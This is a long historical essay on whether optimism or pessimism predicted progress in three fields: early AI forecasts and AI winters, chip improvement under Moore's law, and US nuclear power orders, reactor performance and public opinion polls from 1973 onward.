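Good was unusual in stating his uncertainty. In 1959 he estimated that the machine was twenty years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put the date between about 1972 and 1989. The estimate was conditional on someone building the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His expected date hardly changed at first, from about 1979 to about 1978, but by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994. After eleven years of research, he thought the goal was 24 years away, up from 20 in 1959.

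Chess was one source of the optimism. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that the same principles would then work elsewhere. Some also expected to learn how the mind works within a few years. Both beliefs were wrong. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, could do little else.

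Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted AI forecasts, but it sounds less extreme in context. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

### A doubtful quotation and a better survey

The period's most extravagant forecast appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare and play office politics. It would then teach itself to genius level within months.

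Minsky probably never said it. He vehemently denied the quotation when it appeared and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot featured in the article, recalled that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described seeing the robot roam the halls although nobody had demonstrated anything to him. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". No recording exists to settle the matter, and Muehlhauser points out that Minsky's later account of his own views may be unreliable. Even without this quotation, the 1967 forecast in Minsky's own book shows his optimism.

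A 1972 survey is a better measure of expert mood because it includes people who would never have volunteered a forecast. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser gives the sample size as 67, while AI Impacts gives it as 63. No computer had reached that level by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the largest group was right.

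The famous forecasts look unrepresentative when compared with Michie's survey. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examined six public forecasts made before 1980, all of which predicted human-level AI within 30 years. The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years, which is further off than in most surveys since 2005. The comparison is rough because Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, but it still suggests that optimists published their forecasts while doubters mostly kept quiet. The survey also followed several years of disappointing results, so it can't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

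### The doubters

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Dreyfus described striking early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought this happened because people don't solve such problems by checking possibilities one by one according to rules. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board and notices where something interesting is happening before calculating any moves. A listener uses context to pick the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence without considering the others. Programmers had no way to write these abilities down as rules, so Dreyfus concluded that more work of the same kind would not lead to general intelligence. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had also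 taken some early results as a sign that they were on the right path.

Histories of AI disagree about whether Dreyfus was badly misinformed or right on many counts. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, because he had little hope for an attack on AI by a philosopher whose dissertation was on Martin Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he judged that it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers barely answered Dreyfus and often misstated his arguments when they did. Dreyfus was careless in places, writing that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Anyone who took him literally would have drawn far too strong a conclusion. Muehlhauser admits he can't know whether the report would have persuaded him in 1965, without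 fifty years of hindsight.

Other critics were much less convincing. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem in mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence, but he never explained why the same theorem would not rule out human intelligence. Readers at the time could not tell good critics from bad ones by the tone of their writing.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, was more careful than either side. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually hard for computers and might need a different type of machine, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple job. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers,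 asked "how long do we have to wait?" after hearing Minsky's bets on what machines would eventually do.

Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the subject for fewer than 15 hours in those years and had talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks that after 40 hours of study he would probably have come to agree with Shannon and Pierce. If he is right, a week of reading would have been a better guide than the general mood in the field.

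### Faster chips and the fear of automation

Shannon was as right about hardware as about AI. In 1961 he was almost certain that within a decade new components would shrink transistor circuits about as much as transistors had shrunk vacuum-tube circuits. In 1963 he wrote that forecasts are "more often than not" far too conservative, because people tend to extend the past in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially.

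In April 1965, Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the most famous exponential forecast. He observed that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply fit on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and projected that it would keep doubling every year for another ten years. From about 64 components in 1965, that meant about 65,000 (64 × 2¹⁰) by 1975. The same starting point shows what Shannon meant. Someone who saw the number rise from 32 to 64 in the latest year and expected it to grow by 32 every year would have forecast 384 components in 1975, about 170 times too few if Moore was right.

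Chips improved at close to the rate Moore had predicted. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, roughly 36 times the 1965 figure, or one doubling every fourteen months. In 1975 Moore lengthened the expected doubling time to two years, and the growth continued for decades. In 1961 Minsky thought the IBM 704 might just be able to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.

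Public optimism about computers in the 1960s was mixed with fear, as many Americans worried that automatic machines would take their jobs. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing workers. In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists warned President Johnson in a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer people. A commission that Johnson set up reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general, and that weak demand was the main cause of high unemployment. American unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969.

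The people who feared automation expected rapid technical progress but were gloomy about its effects, much like those who fear AI now. They were right that computers would improve quickly and spread, but wrong about how soon this would leave large numbers of people without work. Their anxiety would have been a poor reason to expect little from computing, which improved faster than any other technology of the century.

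### One mood and three outcomes

By 1973, high expert hopes had preceded a takeoff in computer hardware, a slow and costly build-up of atomic power, and a long delay in AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that optimism leads progress. Optimism helps predict rapid progress only if it is more common before rapid progress than before slow progress or failure. If experts are equally hopeful before each outcome, someone in 1960 who gave a new technology a one-in-three chance of rapid progress would have had no reason to change that estimate on learning that experts were hopeful. Optimism did come first in all three cases, but the delay varied too much for anyone to have used it as an indicator: close to zero for chips, about sixteen years for full-scale commercial reactors and more than fifty years for human-level AI.

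Some of the optimism about atomic power also brought about the industry's growth. General Electric sold reactors at a loss to create a market, utilities copied one another, and reactors got built. The optimism preceded the growth but was no guide to costs, which the optimists got most wrong.

The other claims don't hold across all three technologies either. The contrarian claim fits AI, where the highest hopes preceded the first of the slumps known as AI winters, and the record reactor orders of 1973, but it doesn't fit chips. The claim that mood lags progress has some support from Moore, who became confident after watching six years of growth, but utilities ordered their reactors before they had seen any results. As with the experts before 1945, mood seems to have had no stable relation to progress.

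All three technologies developed during the Cold War with government money, and all three inspired optimism, so they cannot show what follows gloom. Within those limits, the kind of evidence behind a forecast was a better guide to its accuracy than the forecaster's enthusiasm. Moore had a measured trend in the quantity he was forecasting. The utilities had a price that General Electric had set below cost, and Simon had programs that worked on small problems and a theory that large ones would be similar.

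## Nuclear power since 1973: orders, performance and public support

Good figures exist for American reactor orders, reactor performance and public support, and the three changed at different times. Utilities ordered a record number of reactors in 1973 and almost none after 1974, several years before the public turned against new plants. Existing reactors ran poorly through most of the 1980s and then improved greatly while most Americans still opposed building more.

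The table's figures for orders, cancellations and capacity factors come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. A capacity factor is the electricity plants produce as a share of what they would produce at full power all year. The last column comes from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011), which lists answers since 1976 to a question about building more plants.

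| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Average capacity factor | For and against more plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 53.5% | no poll |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 47.8% | no poll |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 54.7% | 61% to 22% |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 58.4% | 52% to 42% (May) |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 56.3% | 47% to 47% |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 54.4% | 27% to 65% |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 56.9% | 19% to 78% (May) |
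| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 66.0% | 22% to 76% |
| 2001 | 0 | 0 | 89.4% | 42% to 52% (June) |

### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, quotes the AEC's last annual review of the industry, for 1974. Two "entirely unexpected developments" had upset the industry's plans. Demand for electricity fell as customers reacted to higher bills and appeals to save energy, and inflation made it harder for utilities to raise money. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

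American utilities ordered 41 reactors from 1974 to 1978 and finished none of them. They eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered, including 53 before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Davis concludes that the American nuclear build ended in 1974, rather than as a result of the accident. The accident may have hastened some of the other 71 cancellations, which came in 1979 or later, but by then utilities were ordering hardly any new reactors.

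Public opinion still leaned in favour of nuclear power in those years. In a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll, 48% favoured more nuclear plants and 31% opposed them, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center archive. A Harris poll that year found 61% in favour and 22% opposed.

People were less willing to accept a plant nearby. Gallup found in 1976 that 45% were against one in their area and 42% were not. By October 1978, 56% opposed a plant in their community, though supporters of new plants in general still outnumbered opponents two to one. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, a leader of American reactor development, had already called public acceptance the most serious question facing nuclear energy when supporters outnumbered opponents three to one.

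### What the accidents did to opinion

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than forty polls from the following ten months. In the Harris series, supporters' lead over opponents shrank from 26 points before the accident to 1 point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points in August, disappeared for a while in the autumn when an official commission published its findings, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. According to *Public opinion and nuclear energy*, supporters were still 5 to 10 points ahead in mid-1981.

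Resources was therefore right that the accident had not destroyed support, but it was published before the larger fall. By April 1983 opponents led by 65% to 27%, although there had been no comparable accident since 1979. Part of this change may be due to differences in how the polls worded the question. Harris, which supplied the figures up to 1980, asked about building more plants "in the United States". ABC News and The Washington Post report that their own polls asked about building more "at this time". Someone who liked nuclear power could say no to that because the country had enough electricity.

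The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who studied these polls for many years, gave two different accounts of how American opinion responded to Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he writes that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl "crystallized" their opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports his view that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

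Dated polls support part of each account. In the ABC News/Washington Post series, opposition to new plants was 67% in January 1985 and 68% four days after the Chernobyl explosion, when news from the Soviet Union was still scarce. It reached 78% on 19 May 1986. Chernobyl added about ten points to an existing majority, and the increase was still there in 1990. HuffPost, using other polls, dates the first majority against new plants to the aftermath of Chernobyl, at 62%. A reader who saw only those polls would reasonably conclude that the accident had turned most of the public against new plants.

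Answers also depend on whether pollsters ask about building plants or about using them. In an April 1986 USA Today poll, 47% of those who opposed new plants wanted to keep the existing ones running, while 45% wanted to shut them. Bisconti Research asks about using nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity". Its report *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* shows that support in its polls dipped slightly after Chernobyl and was higher by the autumn. The firm's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* acknowledges that the industry's trade association set up the polling programme in 1983 to guide its communications.

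Promising safety in a poll question affects the answers more than any other wording. Resources compared twelve questions from 1979 about new plants, each with a statement about safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question gave. Some other changes in wording matter much less. In June 2001, 42% favoured building more plants "at this time", and 46% supported federal action to build them for the country's energy needs.

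After the March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, 64% of Americans opposed new plants, up from 53% in 2008. About half said the accident had not affected their confidence in American plants. Support for using nuclear energy did not reach its lowest point in Gallup's polls, 44%, until 2016. Gallup thought cheap oil and gas were a more likely reason for the decline than fear of accidents.

### Reactors that ran better

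A 1,000 MW reactor running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Its capacity factor is 57% if it produces 5.0 billion and 90% if it produces 7.9 billion. Refuelling, breakdowns and safety shutdowns lower the figure. Capacity factor is a good measure of how steadily a plant runs, but it does not reflect construction cost.

Early performance was worse than the industry's promoters believed. The AEC calculated in 1974 that nuclear plants could still compete with coal if their average capacity factor fell from 75% to 53%. The Energy Information Administration later put that year's average at 47.8%, below the break-even point, though the AEC may have left out plants that were still starting up. The average was still only 57.4% in 1987, more than a decade after the boom in orders.

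The average capacity factor of US reactors then rose to 66% in 1990, 77% in 1995 and 88% in 2000. Blake (2011), in *Public opinion has changed. So has nuclear power*, describes the same change using three-year medians, which rose from the low 60s before Three Mile Island to about 90%. His figures cover only reactors that were still running in 2010, so they leave out poor performers that had closed. The government's averages include those reactors and show a similar rise. However, they exaggerate the rise a little because they counted five Tennessee Valley Authority reactors, shut in 1985 over safety problems, as operable while they produced nothing.

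Between 1990 and 2000, annual nuclear output grew from 577 to 754 billion kilowatt-hours, although total capacity fell slightly. The extra electricity was about what 23 new 1,000 MW reactors would have supplied. Anyone who judged the industry by its lack of orders or by the polls would have missed this growth. In a March 1999 poll that Rosa cites, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

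Blake attributes the change mainly to better management. Many utility executives had bought reactors assuming they were like any other power plant, and in the late 1990s utilities began selling the reactors to companies that understood the technology. Engineers gained more authority, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up an institute to raise standards while the regulator became stricter. Blake admits he inferred most of this from long observation. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* adds market pressure, better technology and shared good practice as causes. Constellation, which has the best record among large operators, has 21 reactors that once belonged to seven companies. But large fleets don't always do better, since the typical multi-site operator had a slightly lower capacity factor in 2022–2024 than the typical reactor.

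If Blake is right about the reforms, the accident at Three Mile Island worsened public opinion of nuclear power and also helped to improve its performance. Public pessimism would then not have predicted or caused the improvement.

Many people seem unaware of how well nuclear plants now run. In a 2025 survey, Bisconti Research showed respondents a graph in which nuclear plants had a higher average capacity factor than wind, solar or hydroelectric plants. After they saw it, the share who strongly favoured nuclear energy rose from 29% to 44%, and the share opposed fell from 28% to 15%. Respondents gave both answers during the same survey, so the effect may not have lasted.

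### Support since 1994 and the reactors that followed

Support for using nuclear energy was 57% when Gallup first asked its current question in 1994, and opinion was evenly split by 2001. Support rose to 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and was 61% in March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* notes that support has generally been higher when oil was expensive. That would explain why support fell in the 2010s while capacity factors stayed near 90%.

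People still express reluctance when asked more specific questions. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021 and the highest share so far. But 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and 45% favoured one. The gap was much wider in 2001–2007, when opponents led by 13 to 29 points.

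The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports far higher figures, with 77% in favour of nuclear energy and 71% agreeing that the country should "definitely build more" plants, up from 47% in 1998. The survey used an online panel. The other 23% were opposed, with nobody recorded as undecided, but only 35% of respondents held a strong view either way. The levels in the two series are not comparable, but both show support rising in recent years.

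Construction has not followed these swings. From 2007 to 2009, American companies filed 18 licence applications for 28 reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. Only two of those reactors have started up, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. They were due in 2016 and 2017, began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The owners of two other part-built reactors abandoned them in 2017 (Patel, 2018). The number of operable reactors fell from 112 in 1990 to 94 in 2025.

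The high public support of 2010 was therefore not followed by a construction boom. It is too early to tell whether the recent rise in support will be, because reactors take years to license and build. Large technology companies have promised to help expand nuclear power to supply their data centres, but similar promises had little effect after 2007.

### Did opposition stop construction?

Reactor orders had already dwindled to four in 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Some people nonetheless think public resistance killed nuclear power. In the early 1980s Cohen and Lichter argued in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* that activists, worried citizens and above all the mass media had taken control of decisions that once belonged to professionals, and they pointed out that nobody had ordered a reactor since the accident.

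The best evidence on causes is the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), which examined the first 100 cancelled reactors. Its researchers took the reasons from regulators' written decisions in the most expensive cases and asked the utilities about the rest. Most cancellations had more than one cause:

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
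| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other sources of power became cheaper | 18 |

State authorities also refused to certify six reactors. Utilities might have preferred to blame outside forces over their own mistakes, so the researchers compared the stated reasons with industry-wide figures.

Slower growth in electricity demand fits the fall in reactor orders well. Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, which doubles it in ten years. By the early 1980s they expected between 1.8% and 4.2%, depending on the region. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 MW would need about 19,700 MW in ten years at 7% growth, but only about 13,400 MW at 3%, a difference of about six large reactors. Government experts also overestimated demand. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) reports that in 1974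 the AEC projected a need for the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, when about 500 would have produced all the electricity Americans used.

Weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, because utilities cancelled about 110,000 MW of nuclear plants from 1972 to 1982 but only about 23,000 MW of fossil-fuel plants. Nuclear plants cost more to build and took longer, so high interest rates hurt them more. At 5% interest, a dollar spent at the start of an eight-year project costs $1.48 by the time the plant opens. At 10% it costs $2.14, or $3.14 if the project takes twelve years. Utilities also relied more on lenders and share buyers, who by then supplied over half of new capital, up from 30% in the early 1960s.

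Regulation made projects longer and more expensive. After Three Mile Island, for example, the government issued no operating licences for ten months and required approved evacuation plans. The Energy Information Administration judged that regulation alone did not justify cancelling a plant, but that the delays and costs it added could. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributed some of the industry's problems to its early rush into large reactors. It noted that some utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost and run them well under the same regulatory system.

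Opponents could act through that system, which makes it hard to separate regulation from public resistance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, they legally challenged 73% of the licence applications filed from 1970 to 1972. Heritage, a conservative think tank, is hostile to such challenges. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until there was a solution for nuclear waste. The ban helped end the two-reactor Sundesert project. On Long Island, state and county officials resisted the finished Shoreham plant because they doubted that people could escape in an accident. The plant received a full licence in April 1989, shut two months later and never restarted.

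But protest often failed. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977, and one of its two planned reactors now runs at about 92% of capacity. Direct local or environmental opposition appears in only a few of the Energy Information Administration's 100 cases.

Voters in some European countries had more power over nuclear policy. Austrians voted in 1978 to ban nuclear energy, and Italy ended its programme after a referendum in 1987. In France, opposition had been declining since 1977, and Resources reported that Three Mile Island did not stop the decline, even though 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic and only 13% thought France was immune to such an accident. The French government had decided on a large programme in 1974, and a state-owned utility then built reactors to standard designs until they supplied about three quarters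 of the country's electricity. France had both calmer public opinion and easier financing, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. However, the recorded decline in opposition did not prompt the programme, which began about three years earlier.

Worldwide reactor startups fell from about 20 a year in the 15 years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident to about four a year by 1991. This drop can be misread as a result of the accident, because reactors take so long to build that most of those that could have opened in 1991 depended on decisions made before the accident.

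Money and demand are therefore the most likely causes of the collapse in orders from 1974 to 1978. Public opposition probably mattered more afterwards, because it added to costs and made a return to nuclear power look risky. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment listed it as one of five deterrents, along with uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems and regulation. A few years later GAO, Congress's auditing agency, said that no new plants were on the way because of costs and strong public opposition.

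### Mood against orders and performance

Public support did not lead progress in either building or running reactors. Supporters well outnumbered opponents in 1976, just before a decade in which reactors performed poorly and orders did not recover. Support reached a record in 2010, but only three reactors have started up since, one of them under a construction permit from 1973. The claim that mood lags progress fits the first half of the period better, because support fell about seven years after orders did. However, the accidents and the fear of nuclear weapons explain that fall better than the lack of orders, which most people probably didn't know about. Support later recovered although construction did not.

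The contrarian claim fits reactor performance between 1976 and 2001, when high public support preceded stagnation and low support preceded a large improvement. But this is only one swing in support, and the reforms after Three Mile Island may explain the improvement. Since 2001, support has risen and fallen while capacity factors have stayed near 90%, which leaves little room for them to rise. Over the whole period, public mood again appears to have had no stable relation to progress.

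Public expectations about nuclear power changed much less than public support for it. Rosa found that large majorities consistently expected it to be an important source of electricity, even when most people opposed building plants. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 87% said it would be important in the years ahead, a share that had stayed fairly steady while support fluctuated. Because this belief remained so common through decades with almost no construction, nobody could have used it to predict when construction would resume.

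Scientists were more favourable to nuclear power than the public was. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) reports that 72% of a random sample of American scientists, surveyed a year after the accident, rated the safety of nuclear plants highly. Their confidence preceded the rise in capacity factors but did not lead to new orders. Utility executives, whose mood directly determined construction, were most optimistic in 1973, a year before they began postponing dozens of reactors.

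## Computing from 1973 to 2009: AI slumps, faster machines and internet shares

In 1973, while American utilities were ordering a record number of reactors, Britain's scientific establishment lost confidence in artificial intelligence. Over the next twenty years the field went through two AI winters, when funding and interest fell after disappointed hopes, but computers kept getting faster. In the 1990s investors became enthusiastic about the internet, and its use kept growing after internet shares had lost most of their value.

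### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's opinion, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from specialists.

After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill found that most researchers admitted to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment". He judged that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and chess masters beat them easily.

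Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider 100,000 five-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, as chemists did for DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. Lighthill therefore thought a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic before the end of the century.

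He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but criticised the robotics and language research that was supposed to connect the two. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this was basic research with its own aim of discovering what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The effect in the United States was milder. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, moved money from robotics to projects with a clearer military use. DARPA also ended a five-year programme on speech recognition, although one system had nearly reached the programme's 1,000-word target and may have exceeded it. Nobody had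 settled the details of the tests in advance, so some managers considered the programme a failure. But DARPA's funding of the three leading universities hardly fell, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

The change in experts' expectations lasted longer. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated trends in computer power. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years".

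### How an expert system worked

Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. The first big commercial success was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of computer parts, and a typical order had about 90. Someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out where each part went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs.

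R1 had a working memory, which held facts about the current order, and a list of if–then rules. At each step it found the rules whose conditions matched the facts and carried out one of them, favouring rules written for more specific situations. That changed the facts, so different rules matched at the next step. Under one rule, simplified here, R1 checked for panel space if the next part was a certain terminal interface with no panel space assigned and a suitable rack had enough free slots. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

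The first version of R1, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that he guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so the special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a test on 50 orders that autumn, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

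R1 needed more and more rules as DEC introduced new products. It did not learn from experience, so people had to question specialists, record their knowledge and correct the program's mistakes. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, an AI specialist at DEC, reports that the system had grown to 2,500 rules and that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to learn to maintain R1 themselves. The company then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* adds that R1 later needed expensive rewriting.

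The program was still a bargain for DEC. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the savings as $25 million a year, while a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes gives $40 million a year by 1986. McDermott's team had needed less than one person-year of work to make the program ready for use.

Other companies followed, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers in 1981, Britain restored its AI funding, and in 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing Program. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was mainly about useful, narrow systems, and that most of the enthusiasts did not expect human-level AI soon.

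### The 1984 panel and the slump after 1987

Some researchers were uneasy even as the money arrived. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the field's main American conference in 1984. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale University, described a worst case in which, five years later, the military's self-driving vehicles and Japan's project had failed and every start-up had gone bust. Researchers would then rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this an "AI Winter".

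Drew McDermott did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely, although people now remember the panel as a prediction of the slump. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried speaker. He expected large companies to staff their AI groups with people who had little training, and then to lose patience and complain to senior Pentagon officials. John McDermott, R1's creator, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among makers of AI machines and expert systems, but he thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

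Ohlander's forecast was the most accurate for the next few years. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. Federal funding for AI research still rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, by the National Research Council's figures. New spending under the Strategic Computing Program was cut in 1988, and interest in expert systems kept falling until about 1993.

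Progress in computing was partly responsible for the collapse. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had improved so quickly that few customers still needed a Lisp machine. An investor who took the failure of the Lisp machine makers as evidence that computing had stalled would have been mistaken. The doubts about expert systems were better founded. Many of these systems were "brittle", meaning that a small change in knowledge or working practice made them useless. Others remained in service, and by one estimate in 1997, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

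### What improved during the slumps

Processors improved throughout the period. Intel's 8086 chip of 1978 had 29,000 transistors and ran at 5 million cycles a second. Its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at about 1.5 billion cycles a second. The number of transistors therefore doubled about every two years, as Gordon Moore had projected in 1975. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead.

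Speech recognition benefited from the faster hardware and from a different method. At Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, James and Janet Baker stopped trying to make a program understand what a speaker meant. Their program estimated how well each word fitted the sound and how likely it was to follow the previous words. "Two" and "too" sound the same, for example, but "two" is far more likely between "I want" and "tickets". The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems. The National Research Council's account of their work gives a rough series:

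| Date | Vocabulary | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1,000 words | Continuous speech, but about an hour of mainframe time per sentence |
| 1988 | 8,000 words | On a personal computer, with a pause after each word |
| 1990 | 5,000 words | Continuous speech on a personal computer, in a demonstration |
| 1997 | 23,000 words | Continuous speech on a personal computer, in a product on sale |

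Vocabulary size is an imperfect measure because it doesn't show how many words the programs got wrong. But the gain was large, and it continued through the boom of the early 1980s and the slump that followed. DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech research in 1984, so the boom probably contributed to results that came after it ended.

Confidence in neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by adjustable connections, also recovered. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that simple versions could not do certain things, and research funding soon fell to almost nothing. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error,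 and adjusts each connection slightly. By 1989 a group at Bell Labs led by Yann LeCun had used it to train a network on handwritten digits from American mail. The network misread about one new digit in twenty. By 1998 a system based on this work was reading several million bank cheques a day.

Even the self-driving vehicles in Drew McDermott's worst case eventually worked. No car got as far as eight miles in DARPA's desert race for driverless cars in March 2004, but five cars finished a 132-mile course in October 2005.

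### How well the gloom about AI held up

In 1972, Lighthill tried to forecast the next 25 years of AI. He correctly predicted that nobody would build a general system by 1997. He also predicted that AI would split into specialised fields close to their applications. That largely happened, and the National Research Council noted in 1999 that most of AI's commercial successes were hidden inside larger software systems.

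Lighthill was wrong about how far machines could get by learning from examples. He thought this was feasible in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. But Dragon put a speech recognition program with a 23,000-word vocabulary on sale in 1997, and by then neural networks were reading handwriting. Learning from examples later became the basis of the most capable AI systems. Lighthill had judged the methods he studied soundly, but his pessimism was a poor long-range forecast because researchers changed the methods. He partly recognised this limit and refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000.

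Of the four claims about mood and progress, the claim that mood lags progress fits AI best in these years. Disappointment set in after two decades of missed goals, and companies became enthusiastic after R1 showed that an expert system could save money. The unease of 1984 is some evidence that expert mood can lead, because it came three years before the market collapsed. However, that unease was about customers and funding, and it gave no sign that speech and handwriting recognition were about to improve.

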